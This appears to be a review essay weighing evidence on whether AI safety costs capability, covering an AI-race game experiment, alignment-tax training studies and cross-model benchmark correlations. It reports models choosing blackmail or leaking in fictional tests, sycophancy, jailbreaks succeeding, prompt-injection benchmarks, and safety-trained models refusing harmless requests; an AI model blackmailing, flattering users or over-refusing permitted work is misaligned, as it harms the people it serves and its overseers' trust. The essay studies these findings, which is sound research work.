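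### What the researchers found afterwards

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how choices depended on what had already happened in a race. They analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants with a regression that estimates how the odds of choosing Unsafe change with each factor while the others stay fixed. The odds are the probability of choosing Unsafe divided by that of choosing Safe.

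The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest model, when a player was about level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). If such a player had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, the chance would be about 65 percent after an Unsafe one.

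The evidence on race position, which gave the paper its title, is much less consistent. A negative coefficient in the table below means players chose Unsafe less often the further ahead they were. The p-value is the probability of a coefficient at least this far from zero if there were no real relation.

| Model | Coefficient per step ahead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Previous moves and position as separate factors | +0.106 | between 0.05 and 0.10 |
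| The same, plus the player's first-round choice | +0.065 | above 0.10 |
| Position may matter differently after different moves | -0.238 | 0.113 |
| The same, plus the player's first-round choice | -0.296 | 0.048 |
| Planned model for risk attitudes, with a separate baseline for each pair | -0.286 | 0.064 |

Only one of the five coefficients is significant at the 5 percent level, and the two simplest models have positive coefficients. The three negative coefficients apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. In that case, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by 26 percent in the model with the significant result. The same model implies that each step ahead raised the odds by about 19 percent if the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe.

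The position result has a p-value of 0.048, which would be modest support if Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered that one coefficient. But their analysis was exploratory, so readers have to allow for other analyses they might have reported. A common correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. With this correction, the position result would not be significant even with two comparisons, while the response to a rival's move, with a p-value of about 0.002, would still be significant with twenty.

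The evidence that players respond to a rival's Unsafe move isn't conclusive either. In the planned model, such a move multiplies the odds that a player chooses Unsafe by only 1.3 (p = 0.057). However, the model may understate this effect because it gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. If a pair's level is high because its members copied each other, the model would attribute some of that copying to the pair's general level.

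Pham and colleagues refitted the model with the significant position result and got almost exactly the same coefficients. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but the refit isn't a replication because it used the same data.

### Whether falling behind drives anything

Even a reliable negative coefficient wouldn't show that falling behind makes people choose Unsafe, because the players' own choices, rather than the experimenters, determined their positions. An Unsafe move takes a player half a step further than a Safe one, so the gap between two players is always half the difference in how many times they have chosen Unsafe. Players who are behind have therefore chosen Safe more often than their rivals.

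This could hide a real effect. People who habitually choose Unsafe tend to be ahead, and Pham and colleagues report that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. If habit raises the coefficient, controlling for habit should lower it. Adding the first-round choice, a rough measure of habit, does lower the coefficient in both kinds of model. So the title may be right, but the experiment provides only weak evidence for it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects, although they make causal claims in their title and abstract.

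The same problem appears when AI models play. Pham and colleagues put language models into races of three to five players. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as risk-seeking, the order reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when it was leading or tied and 50 percent when it was last. Pham and colleagues think the reversal probably arises because frequent Unsafe play puts a model in the lead.

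Language models are also poor substitutes for human participants in these races. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the average rate of Unsafe play ranged from 17 to 83 percent across seven models, compared with 56 percent for people. Some models may not understand the game. When Pham and colleagues quizzed a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

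### Competition compared with no competition

Every participant in the human experiment had a rival, and the competition rules were the same in all three treatments. As Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, the experiment therefore can't show whether competition makes people act less safely. The unsafe option paid more in every round, so people working alone might have chosen it just as often.

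Other experiments do include a group without competition. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to compete or not before a card game that measures risk-taking, and found no overall difference between the two groups. A study of that size would easily miss a small effect.

In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) used a task that more closely resembles cutting short a safety test. Their 400 students guessed whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. They could turn over between 5 and 15 cards before each guess, but had only 100 turns in total, so checking more cards meant making fewer guesses. Some students earned $1.50 for each point they scored. Others competed in groups of five, where the top scorer earned $2.50 a point and the bottom scorer 50 cents.

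Competition reduced checking when students could see both how much their rivals checked and how well they scored. Students who knew nothing about their rivals checked more when they competed, although Brookins and colleagues had expected competition to reduce checking in every condition. Players in the AI race could also watch their rivals, so the results may depend on being able to see them. But the students who checked less weren't necessarily being careless, because turning over the minimum of five cards gave the best expected score.

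The broadest evidence comes from Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*. They had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people across the designs, each of which had a competitive group and a control group. Most designs measured cheating, donations to charity or generosity to other participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144.

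The true effect of competition also varied between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30 percent of such designs. Even a well-run experiment using one design, such as the AI race, is therefore a poor guide to what another design would find.

The intensity of competition may matter more than whether there is any. *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared two-player contests with eight-player ones, and also varied how strongly the outcome depended on performance. People were especially likely to take risks when there were many players and the outcome depended heavily on performance. Experiments with two players may therefore understate how much risk developers take in a crowded industry.

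### Leaders and followers in other contests

Research on other contests partly supports the idea that people who fall behind take more risks. Brookins and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which mutual fund managers made their portfolios riskier when their mid-year results were below average. They also cite a 2003 study in which the leading managers took more risk instead. In a 2014 investment experiment, people who were behind preferred assets with a small chance of a large gain, even when their pay didn't depend on their rank. If people gamble because they dislike being behind, reducing the prize for winning might not stop them.

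Patent-race experiments measure how much players invest in reaching an invention first. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) reports that leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and that the gap between competitors mostly didn't affect investment in the way theory predicted. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports an experiment in which the researchers set the starting positions. Tied players made the most effort and followers the least, with leaders in between. Falling behind seems to have discouraged players in that experiment, although a player who spends less on research might still cut corners.

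### Who suffers the setback

In the AI race game, a setback takes money only from the player who took the risk, and losing the race fully protects a player from a setback. Under the 90 percent cap, a player might therefore sensibly choose to stay half a step behind. In contrast, the harms that people fear most from advanced AI would fall largely on those who didn't take the risk, and a company that lost the race wouldn't escape a catastrophe.

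This difference could bias the results in either direction. People might take more risks if somebody else bore the losses, or fewer out of concern for that person. The small average effect that Huber and colleagues found doesn't settle this, since few of their designs involved anything like an accident. The stakes were also small, with a bonus of at most £5, and individuals made the choices without the boards, regulators and reputations that influence companies.

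### An experiment that would test the claim

A better test of the title's claim would have a computer randomly place each participant one step behind, level with or one step ahead of the rival before the first round. The main prediction, registered in advance, would be that those who start behind choose Unsafe more often in the first round than those who start level. Without the level group, a difference between leaders and followers could mean that followers take more risks or that leaders take fewer. Later rounds would be less informative, because positions would again reflect the players' own choices.

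Researchers could tell participants that they are playing against recorded moves from earlier races. Giving some participants a mostly Safe recording and others a mostly Unsafe one would test whether a rival's behaviour affects participants' later choices. Using recordings would also keep participants from influencing each other.

Another group would have no rival, so that researchers could measure the effect of competition. People in this group would get the same payments each round and face the same setback risk, but a coin toss would decide who got the prize, so speed wouldn't help. In a further group, a setback would also cancel a donation to charity, to test whether people are more careful when others share the loss. The researchers should run all the groups at the same time and assign people to them at random.

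An experiment would need about 600 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an eight-point difference in first-round choices. It would need about 2,100 per group to detect an effect as small as the average that Huber and colleagues found. Fernández Domingos and Han paid participants at most £7 each. At that rate, paying the three groups of 600 needed to test the main prediction would cost at most £12,600.

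## Training experiments that measure the cost of safety in a model

Researchers measure the alignment tax, or safety tax, by training a copy of a model to be safer and giving it and the original the same capability tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the score before safety training minus the score after it. A model that answers 80 percent of a set of maths questions correctly before the training and 75 percent afterwards has a tax of five percentage points. If the score rises, the tax is negative.

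### What the design can show

Differences in size, earlier training or developer could explain why different models score differently, but the two copies share all three. *SAVeR²* (2026) therefore attributes any drop in reasoning scores to the safety training. Apart from chance variation, this is correct for the one model and one method tested, but safety training might cause no drop with another method or in another model.

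Besides the safety lessons, safety training involves a style of writing, a number of passes through the examples and a learning rate, which sets how far each example shifts the model. Further training of any kind can make a model worse at what it learned earlier. To find out how much of a loss in capability comes from safety itself, researchers need a third copy of the model that gets similar training towards some other goal.

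Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, says the term "alignment tax" began informally and cites a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported "minimal regressions" on language tasks after training InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In 2024, Yong Lin and colleagues measured the losses more systematically and found them in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Their best compromise was to average the model's internal numbers from before and after the training.

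*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause. This definition includes a claim that only experiments can establish.

### Large losses in reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known recent measurement. It studied large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Its main model, s1.1-32B, is a version of the open model Qwen-32B-Instruct with extra training in reasoning.

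They trained it on one of two sets of 1,000 safety examples, for five passes. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The examples in SafeChain contain long reasoning. They tested capability with AIME24 (competition maths), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (500 maths problems). To test safety, they gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts and had another model judge the answers.

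| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| The same, then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| The same, then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

Safety training lowered the model's reasoning accuracy by 7.1 points with SafeChain and 30.9 points with DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal made the model much safer, but the drop was larger than the gain from reasoning training. Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when developers train for reasoning first and safety second.

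Their results for two other models fit that conclusion less well. After training with SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point on GPQA, or two of 198 questions. LIMO32B lost eight points, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. Because LIMO32B became less capable without becoming safer, its result reflects a flaw in the training method and not a trade-off between capability and safety.

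A model can also score low after safety training because it refuses to answer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a smaller model, s1.1-7B, on DirectRefusal. They then gave it harmless questions that sound dangerous. It had refused none of them before the training and refused about half afterwards. They think the trained models repeat stock refusals in other answers too, which would include answers to maths problems. A refused maths problem scores zero, whether or not the model could still solve it.

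### Four ways to reduce the loss

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to restrict what safety training may change in a model. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The researchers feed the model 1,000 ordinary questions on general knowledge, maths and programming and record the inputs K that reach each matrix W. They then allow only changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. This means (W + Δ)K = WK, so the matrix gives the same output for those inputs as before.

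Suppose ordinary questions produce inputs of the form (x, 0), while harmful requests produce (x, y). Safety training is then allowed to change only how the matrix transforms the second number. Real inputs rarely fit this pattern exactly, so Niu and colleagues also allow changes along directions that ordinary questions hardly use.

They tested this on the open model Llama3-8B-Instruct, which scored 75.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, before safety training. A standard method that trains on safety labels lowered the score to 62.6 percent, while the score was 76.4 percent with the null-space method. The null-space model also complied with fewer of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection, 0.2 percent compared with 5.7 percent for the standard method.

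In the same experiment, Niu and colleagues used the standard method to train a third copy of Llama on which answers people found more helpful, with no safety goal. That copy scored 60.0 on GSM8K, lower than the safety-trained one, and complied with 57 percent of the HarmBench requests. Since training for helpfulness lowered the GSM8K score by 15 points, much of the 13-point drop after safety training may come from the training method or its data.

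Xie and colleagues suspected that the style of the safety examples causes much of the loss in reasoning ability. Other models or people usually write these examples, so the model learns an unfamiliar way of reasoning along with the safe behavior. In distribution-grounded refinement, the model rewrites each example in its own words before training on it. s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests before safety training, 18.5 after training on the original DirectRefusal examples and 48.7 after training on the rewritten ones. Accuracy also rose with the share of examples rewritten, which supports their explanation.

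In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a model for safety without any written examples. The model answers each question itself, and a frozen copy of it acts as its teacher. The teacher also sees an instruction that steers it towards refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. At every token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, the model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for what should come next.

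The teacher and student disagree mostly within the first ten or so tokens, where a model either starts to refuse or opens with something like "Sure". Training therefore concentrates on those tokens and disturbs the rest less. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of five models, averaged 51.7 on five tests of maths, science and programming. It fell to 39.1 after training on SafeChain, but only to 48.0 with self-distillation. Across all five models, scores fell by an average of 4.5 points with SafeChain and 0.4 with self-distillation.

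Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier, while the model was still learning language from hundreds of billions of tokens. They added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. They then tested whether models chose an aligned or a misaligned action. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent, and from 40 to 6 percent on questions about scenarios the documents didn't cover.

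All the models then received the same further training. Afterward, the model trained without the documents averaged 49 percent on seven capability tests, the model trained on them throughout averaged 45 percent, and models trained on them only near the end averaged 47 percent. Adding the documents late roughly halved the drop in scores and kept most of the benefit.

| Remedy | Model and test | Before safety training | After the comparison method | After the remedy |
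|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space training | Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 75.4 | 62.6 | 76.4 |
| Rewritten examples | s1.1-7B, four reasoning tests | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Self-distillation | Qwen3-0.6B, five tests | 51.7 | 39.1 | 48.0 |
| Alignment documents added late | 6.9-billion-parameter model, seven tests | 49 (a separate model without the documents) | 45 (documents throughout) | 47 |

### Whether the loss was unavoidable

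If one training method causes a loss that another avoids at the same level of safety, the loss came from the first method rather than from safety itself. Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples recovered 30 of the 39 points that s1.1-7B had lost, so at least those 30 were avoidable if the two versions are equally safe.

Training on the rewritten examples made the model slightly less safe, with an average safety score of 96.3, compared with 99.5 for the original examples. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of safe answers to WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, was 82.0 percent with the rewritten examples and 91.6 percent with the originals. The rewritten examples may have recovered some of the reasoning ability by making the model less safe. The null-space and self-distillation results in the table don't have this problem, because those models were also safer on average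 than the ones they were compared with.

On these tests, Xie and colleagues avoided the nine-point loss that remained in s1.1-7B by using a lighter form of training, which leaves the original weights alone and adjusts a small set of added ones. With rewritten examples, this training raised the safety score from 38.3 to 98.7 and the reasoning average from 57.8 to 59.2.

Trade-offs remain despite these results. When Niu and colleagues protected the model's behaviour on a larger number of ordinary questions, it kept more of its capability but became less safe, because the protection limited how much safety training could change the model. Their method improved the available combinations of safety and capability, but developers still have to choose among them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness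 together rather than assume that a loss is unavoidable.

These remedies have arguably worked only in easy conditions. The models are open-weight and have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues ran most of their analysis on a 7-billion-parameter model and say that tests on models with at least 70 billion parameters are necessary.

Safety in these experiments mostly means refusing harmful requests, and even that can be fragile. After Qwen3-8B was self-distilled, human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) worked on it in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. But for 62 percent of the 159 harmful behaviours tested, at least one jailbreak worked, which is all an attacker needs. Tice and colleagues did test for deception and power-seeking, but they used two-option questions because their models were too weak for realistic tasks.

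The 1,000 ordinary questions that Niu and colleagues used to protect Llama's abilities include maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, which also supplied one of their capability tests. Scores held up well on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so the protection extends beyond the questions used. But the largest loss, nearly three points, was on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of answers to open-ended requests and is closer to what people use a chatbot for.

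This reply is fair, but it weakens the evidence for a large safety tax just as much, because Huang and colleagues also used small open models and counted refusals. Anyone who cites their 31-point loss as a warning about the most powerful systems can't consistently dismiss the remedies for being tested on small ones. None of these experiments comes close to testing whether stopping a far stronger model from deceiving its developers would reduce its capability, so that question remains open.

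### When a two-point loss may be noise

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those the test might have contained, the standard error of its 70 percent score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 points. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 2.8 points. If the model scores 68 percent after safety training, the two-point loss is smaller than the margin on either score. It is also smaller than the margin on the difference between the scores, which is about four points if the scores are treated as independent.

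But the scores aren't independent if both versions answer the same questions. Researchers can then compare the versions question by question and count only the results that changed. Suppose 30 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The net loss is 20 questions, or two points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the loss is probably real. If 110 answers got worse and 90 got better, the loss is still two points, but the margin is 2.8 and the data are compatible with no loss. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two percentages.

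Paired items show whether one particular trained model is worse than the original, but not whether the method would do the same damage again, because chance affects each training run, for instance through the order of the examples. Suppose five runs of one method produce losses of 2, 5, 3 and 1 points and a gain of 1. The average loss is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.8. A researcher who did only one of these runs could have reported anything from a 5-point loss to a 1-point gain.

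Huang et al. and Xie et al. both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, apparently with the same settings, and the two papers share an author. The model's MATH500 score fell by 42.8 points in Huang et al. and by 18.2 points in Xie et al. Both tests used the same 500 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference.

Different testing procedures may explain part of it. Xie and colleagues report that another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 19.2 percent on MATH500, while Niu and colleagues report 74.8 percent on MATH, the larger set from which MATH500 is drawn. When papers run the tests so differently, the taxes they report can't safely be compared.

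Few of these papers measure variation between runs. Tice and colleagues say they couldn't, because each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Niu and colleagues give margins that they describe as standard deviations over three independent runs. But for GSM8K, nearly all of these margins are within 0.02 points of the standard error that follows from the number of questions alone, so they may not measure variation between runs at all.

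The 31-point loss is much too big to be noise in the questions. The 7-point loss with SafeChain is less certain than it looks, because AIME24 makes up a third of the average and has only 30 questions, three of which account for nearly half of the loss. Experiments of this size also can't distinguish a remedy that removes the loss entirely from one that leaves a point or two.

### The incentive to start from a large tax

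Researchers who propose a remedy for the safety tax also choose which method to compare it with. Their remedy looks more impressive if the other method performs badly, so they have an incentive to report a large tax first. This needn't involve dishonesty, because people naturally spend more time tuning their own method than someone else's.

The results of the experiments above depend heavily on the choice of comparison. In Niu and colleagues' results for Llama, the standard method lost 13 points on GSM8K, but BFPO, an earlier method that mixes safety data with general data, gained three points and made the model somewhat safer. Compared with BFPO, null-space training improved safety on most tests but didn't preserve any more maths ability. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard method lost only one point and the model complied with more HarmBench requests than before, so there was hardly any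 capability loss to prevent and no safety gain in exchange for it.

Training settings also affect the results. Xie and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high as Fu and colleagues did, and made five passes through the data instead of three. In their lighter form of training, the original examples did not change any of the three refusal scores, which suggests that the comparison model had hardly learned anything. Fu and colleagues took more care with their comparison and retrained the rival method in a way that made it stronger than originally reported.

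Researchers who propose a new safety method have the opposite incentive, to understate how much their own method reduces capability. Tice and colleagues call their loss of two to four points "minimal", although the model without the documents scored only 49. They also say that MMLU scores stayed largely consistent, but they fell from 53 to 47 percent in the models that got the documents late. Independent teams could reduce both problems by tuning the comparison methods themselves and publishing the settings before they run the tests.

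### When safety training seems to help

Some people argue that the alignment tax is often negative, because alignment training may add more usefulness than it removes. Besides teaching a model to refuse some requests, it teaches the model to do what users ask, which was the purpose of InstructGPT's training. A model that knows a great deal is of little use if it doesn't answer the question. DeepSeek likewise described the last stage of training its reasoning model R1 as making the model more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning.

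Qwen3-8B is the clearest apparent case in these experiments of safety improving without a loss of capability. After self-distillation, its average score over five tests rose from 84.0 to 86.6, and its average rate of harmful answers fell from 27 to 2 percent.

The rise comes entirely from two programming tests. Scores on the other three, in maths and science, fell slightly. On HumanEval, one of the programming tests, the model's score rose from 83 to 93 percent. But it rose by almost the same amount after training on SafeChain, which made the model give more harmful answers than before, so greater safety can't explain the improvement. Fu and colleagues ran these tests with a setting that discourages repetition, because models that reason at length sometimes get stuck repeating themselves in code. Perhaps further training of almost any kind helped the model finish its answers.

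The share of harmless requests that Qwen3-8B refused rose from 0.5 to 11 percent on one of two tests. These refusals make the model less useful, but the average of the five capability tests doesn't include them. Whether safety training made this model more useful overall depends on how much weight one gives the refusals compared with the better code.

A negative tax is possible, but the case for it would be stronger if the gain appeared across several kinds of test and several training runs, and did not appear after training without a safety goal.

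### A geometric theory of the tax

Young has tried to explain why the tax is large in some cases and absent in others. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to another. Safety training moves the points by at most a distance B, because developers usually penalize large departures from the original model.

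If the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction is α, the largest safety gain ΔS for a given change in capability ΔC is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Suppose B = 1 and the safety and capability directions are 120 degrees apart, so they partly oppose each other. Moving straight towards safety gains 1 unit of safety and loses 0.5 of capability. A developer who accepts no loss of capability can still gain sin 120°, or 0.87 units of safety, which is only 13 percent less. This is roughly the aim of null-space training. At 90 degrees, the best move for safety doesn't affect capability. At 60 degrees, it raises capability by 0.5, which is a negative tax.

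When there is only one capability, Young's main quantity, the tax rate τ, is the square of cos α, where α is the angle between the safety and capability directions. Squaring removes the sign, so τ is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees. It therefore measures how closely safety and capability are linked, but doesn't show whether improving safety lowers or raises capability. Young describes τ = 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability. By Young's formulas, that is true only if the two directions are exactly opposite. If they coincide, τ is also 1, but safety and capability rise together.

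The theory also distinguishes two reasons why directions might overlap. The first is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so even the directions for unrelated concepts overlap. This accidental overlap should shrink as models grow. The second is that some useful tasks require the same knowledge as harmful ones. Writing persuasively and manipulating people both require a sense of what the other person believes, and the chemistry that helps a student can also help someone make a dangerous compound. Young predicts that the tax on arithmetic and translation will shrink in larger models, while the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry will level off above zero.

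Young shows how the theory could account for the success of null-space training, the results of averaging models and losses that differ between tasks. Young doesn't count these earlier findings as evidence for the theory, because they are consistent with any model that runs continuously from a full trade-off to none. The angle is a free parameter, so the theory can fit a loss of 13 points with one angle and no loss with another. One of the findings is also doubtful. Young credits Huang and colleagues with showing that reasoning suffers more than other capabilities, but their three capability tests all measured reasoning.

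Researchers could properly test the theory by measuring the angles before any safety training and using them to predict which tasks would lose the most performance. Young proposes this experiment but hasn't run it. Researchers would need to keep the sign of each overlap and test enough tasks, because random guessing would rank three tasks correctly one time in six, but six tasks only one time in 720.

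## Comparisons of safety and capability scores across models

Researchers need a model's weights to create versions with and without safety training, and companies rarely give outsiders the weights of their strongest models. Testing finished models is much easier, so many researchers collect safety and capability scores for a dozen or more models from different developers and calculate the correlation between the two scores.

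A correlation between capability and safety scores across models can show whether a model's capability helps to predict its safety, and whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides capability. Whether positive or negative, it can't show what any one developer would have to give up, so it can't establish whether there is a trade-off. Suppose three developers can reach a total of 100, 120 and 140 points, and each divides its points equally between capability and safety. Their models score 50/50, 60/60 and 70/70, so the correlation is +1, even though each developer would have to give up a point of safety to gain a point of capability.

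### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked many safety benchmarks for overlap with capability. They first took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, in subjects such as school maths, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

They then used principal component analysis, which weights the benchmarks so that the weighted sums differ as much as possible between models. This weighted sum, called the first principal component, captured 71 percent of the variation in the scores, so they used it as a single capability score. If there were only two benchmarks and their scores rose together, each weight would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on the first benchmark and two above on the second would score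 0.71 + 1.42, or about 2.1.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that a higher score means a safer model.

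| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | +0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists jailbreaks written by people | -0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventures | -0.50 |
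| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | -0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | -0.88 |

Ren and colleagues compared these numbers with the correlations between pairs of capability benchmarks, which averaged 0.68. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. A developer could raise its score just by building a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They found that around half of the safety benchmarks could be used this way. They treat correlations below 0.40 as low, but warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

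With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 has a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.68, so a benchmark near the 0.40 threshold could belong on either side of it.

The rule was also designed to detect safetywashing rather than trade-offs. It treats MACHIAVELLI's correlation of -0.50 as low, although a negative correlation could indicate a trade-off. The most negative correlation, for WMDP, follows almost directly from how the benchmark is scored. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and reverses the score, so a model that knows more biology will usually score lower.

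Sycophancy is a more interesting case because its definition doesn't require more capable models to flatter their users more. The interval for its correlation, about -0.84 to -0.38, is also well below zero. Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation, -0.66, in base models, which haven't been trained to be chatbots, so that training can't be the whole explanation.

### A trade-off that disappeared

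Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how a correlation can change as a study grows. They tested up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on several safety benchmarks for AI agents. In R-Judge, a model labels records of what agents did as safe or unsafe. AgentHarm asks the model to carry out harmful tasks that take several steps, and gives it a higher safety score the less of each task it completes.

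Across eighteen models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model correctly labelled harmless was +0.02. After testing seven models, Wang and colleagues had found a correlation of -0.64, meaning that the models that did the least harm tended to raise the most false alarms. They interpreted this as a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Such a trade-off could arise because a developer who makes a model more cautious may also make it more likely to label harmless records as harmful.

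A confidence interval would have shown how uncertain the correlation was. The usual method, Ronald Fisher's, converts a correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For the seven models, z is -0.76 and the standard error is 0.5, so the 95% interval (z ± 1.96 standard errors) runs from -1.74 to +0.22. This converts back to correlations from about -0.94 to +0.22. The method is only approximate for rank correlations and small samples, but it shows that the results from seven models were compatible with a nearly perfect trade-off or with none.

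Across seven models, two unrelated scores would still have a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, about 14 percent of the time, and one of at least 0.5 about 27 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues checked this on their own data by drawing random sets of seven from the eighteen models. A quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The result for eighteen models doesn't rule out a moderate trade-off either, because its interval runs from about -0.45 to +0.48. The estimate also depends on how one scores R-Judge. The correlation for the eighteen models is -0.29 when the benchmark's official score replaces the share of harmless records recognised.

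Another of their early correlations shrank in the same way. Scores for recognising harmless R-Judge records had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across twenty. A confidence interval for the first figure would have been falsely reassuring, because it would have run from about 0.43 to 0.97, well above 0.16. Such an interval assumes that models are drawn at random, but researchers usually start with the ones that are easiest to test. They are also more likely to notice an early correlation if it is large, and large correlations in small samples are often partly due to chance.

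### Capability and misaligned acts

The same study gives more direct evidence on whether capability and safety conflict. Wang and colleagues put models into fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information, and recorded 100 decisions for each model. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85 percent of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1 percent. They measured capability as the average of standardized scores on MMLU and the science test GPQA.

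Across 21 models, capability had a correlation of -0.44 with avoiding these acts, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. The interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the models, ran from -0.85 to +0.09. The researchers then added newer models in two batches. Before testing the second batch, they predicted in writing that the correlation across all the models would be between -0.20 and +0.25, and that its interval would exclude -0.44.

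The correlation across all 40 models was -0.16, as predicted, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its interval, from -0.54 to +0.22, still included -0.44. They call the whole analysis exploratory because nobody independently recorded when they wrote their predictions.

The 40 models include the original 21, whose negative correlation had prompted the follow-up. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07. Chance could explain the difference between the two groups (a rough test gives a p-value of about 0.11), but newer models may also differ from older ones. The new results weaken the evidence from the first 21 models that more capable models misbehave more, but they are far from showing that capability makes no difference.

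The evidence is stronger that, in the original models, capability correlated more positively with success at simulated customer-service tasks than with avoiding misaligned acts. Its correlation with task success was +0.60. Among the 20 models with results on both tests, the correlation with task success exceeded the correlation with avoiding misaligned acts by 1.00 (interval 0.49 to 1.48). Wang and colleagues didn't run the customer-service tasks on the newer models, so nobody knows whether this difference holds for them.

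### Safety scores that disagree

Correlations between capability and "safety" can only agree if the safety scores measure roughly the same thing. The scores below, from three benchmarks in the eighteen-model comparison, suggest that the benchmarks measure different things. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. InjecAgent tests whether an agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in what its tools return.

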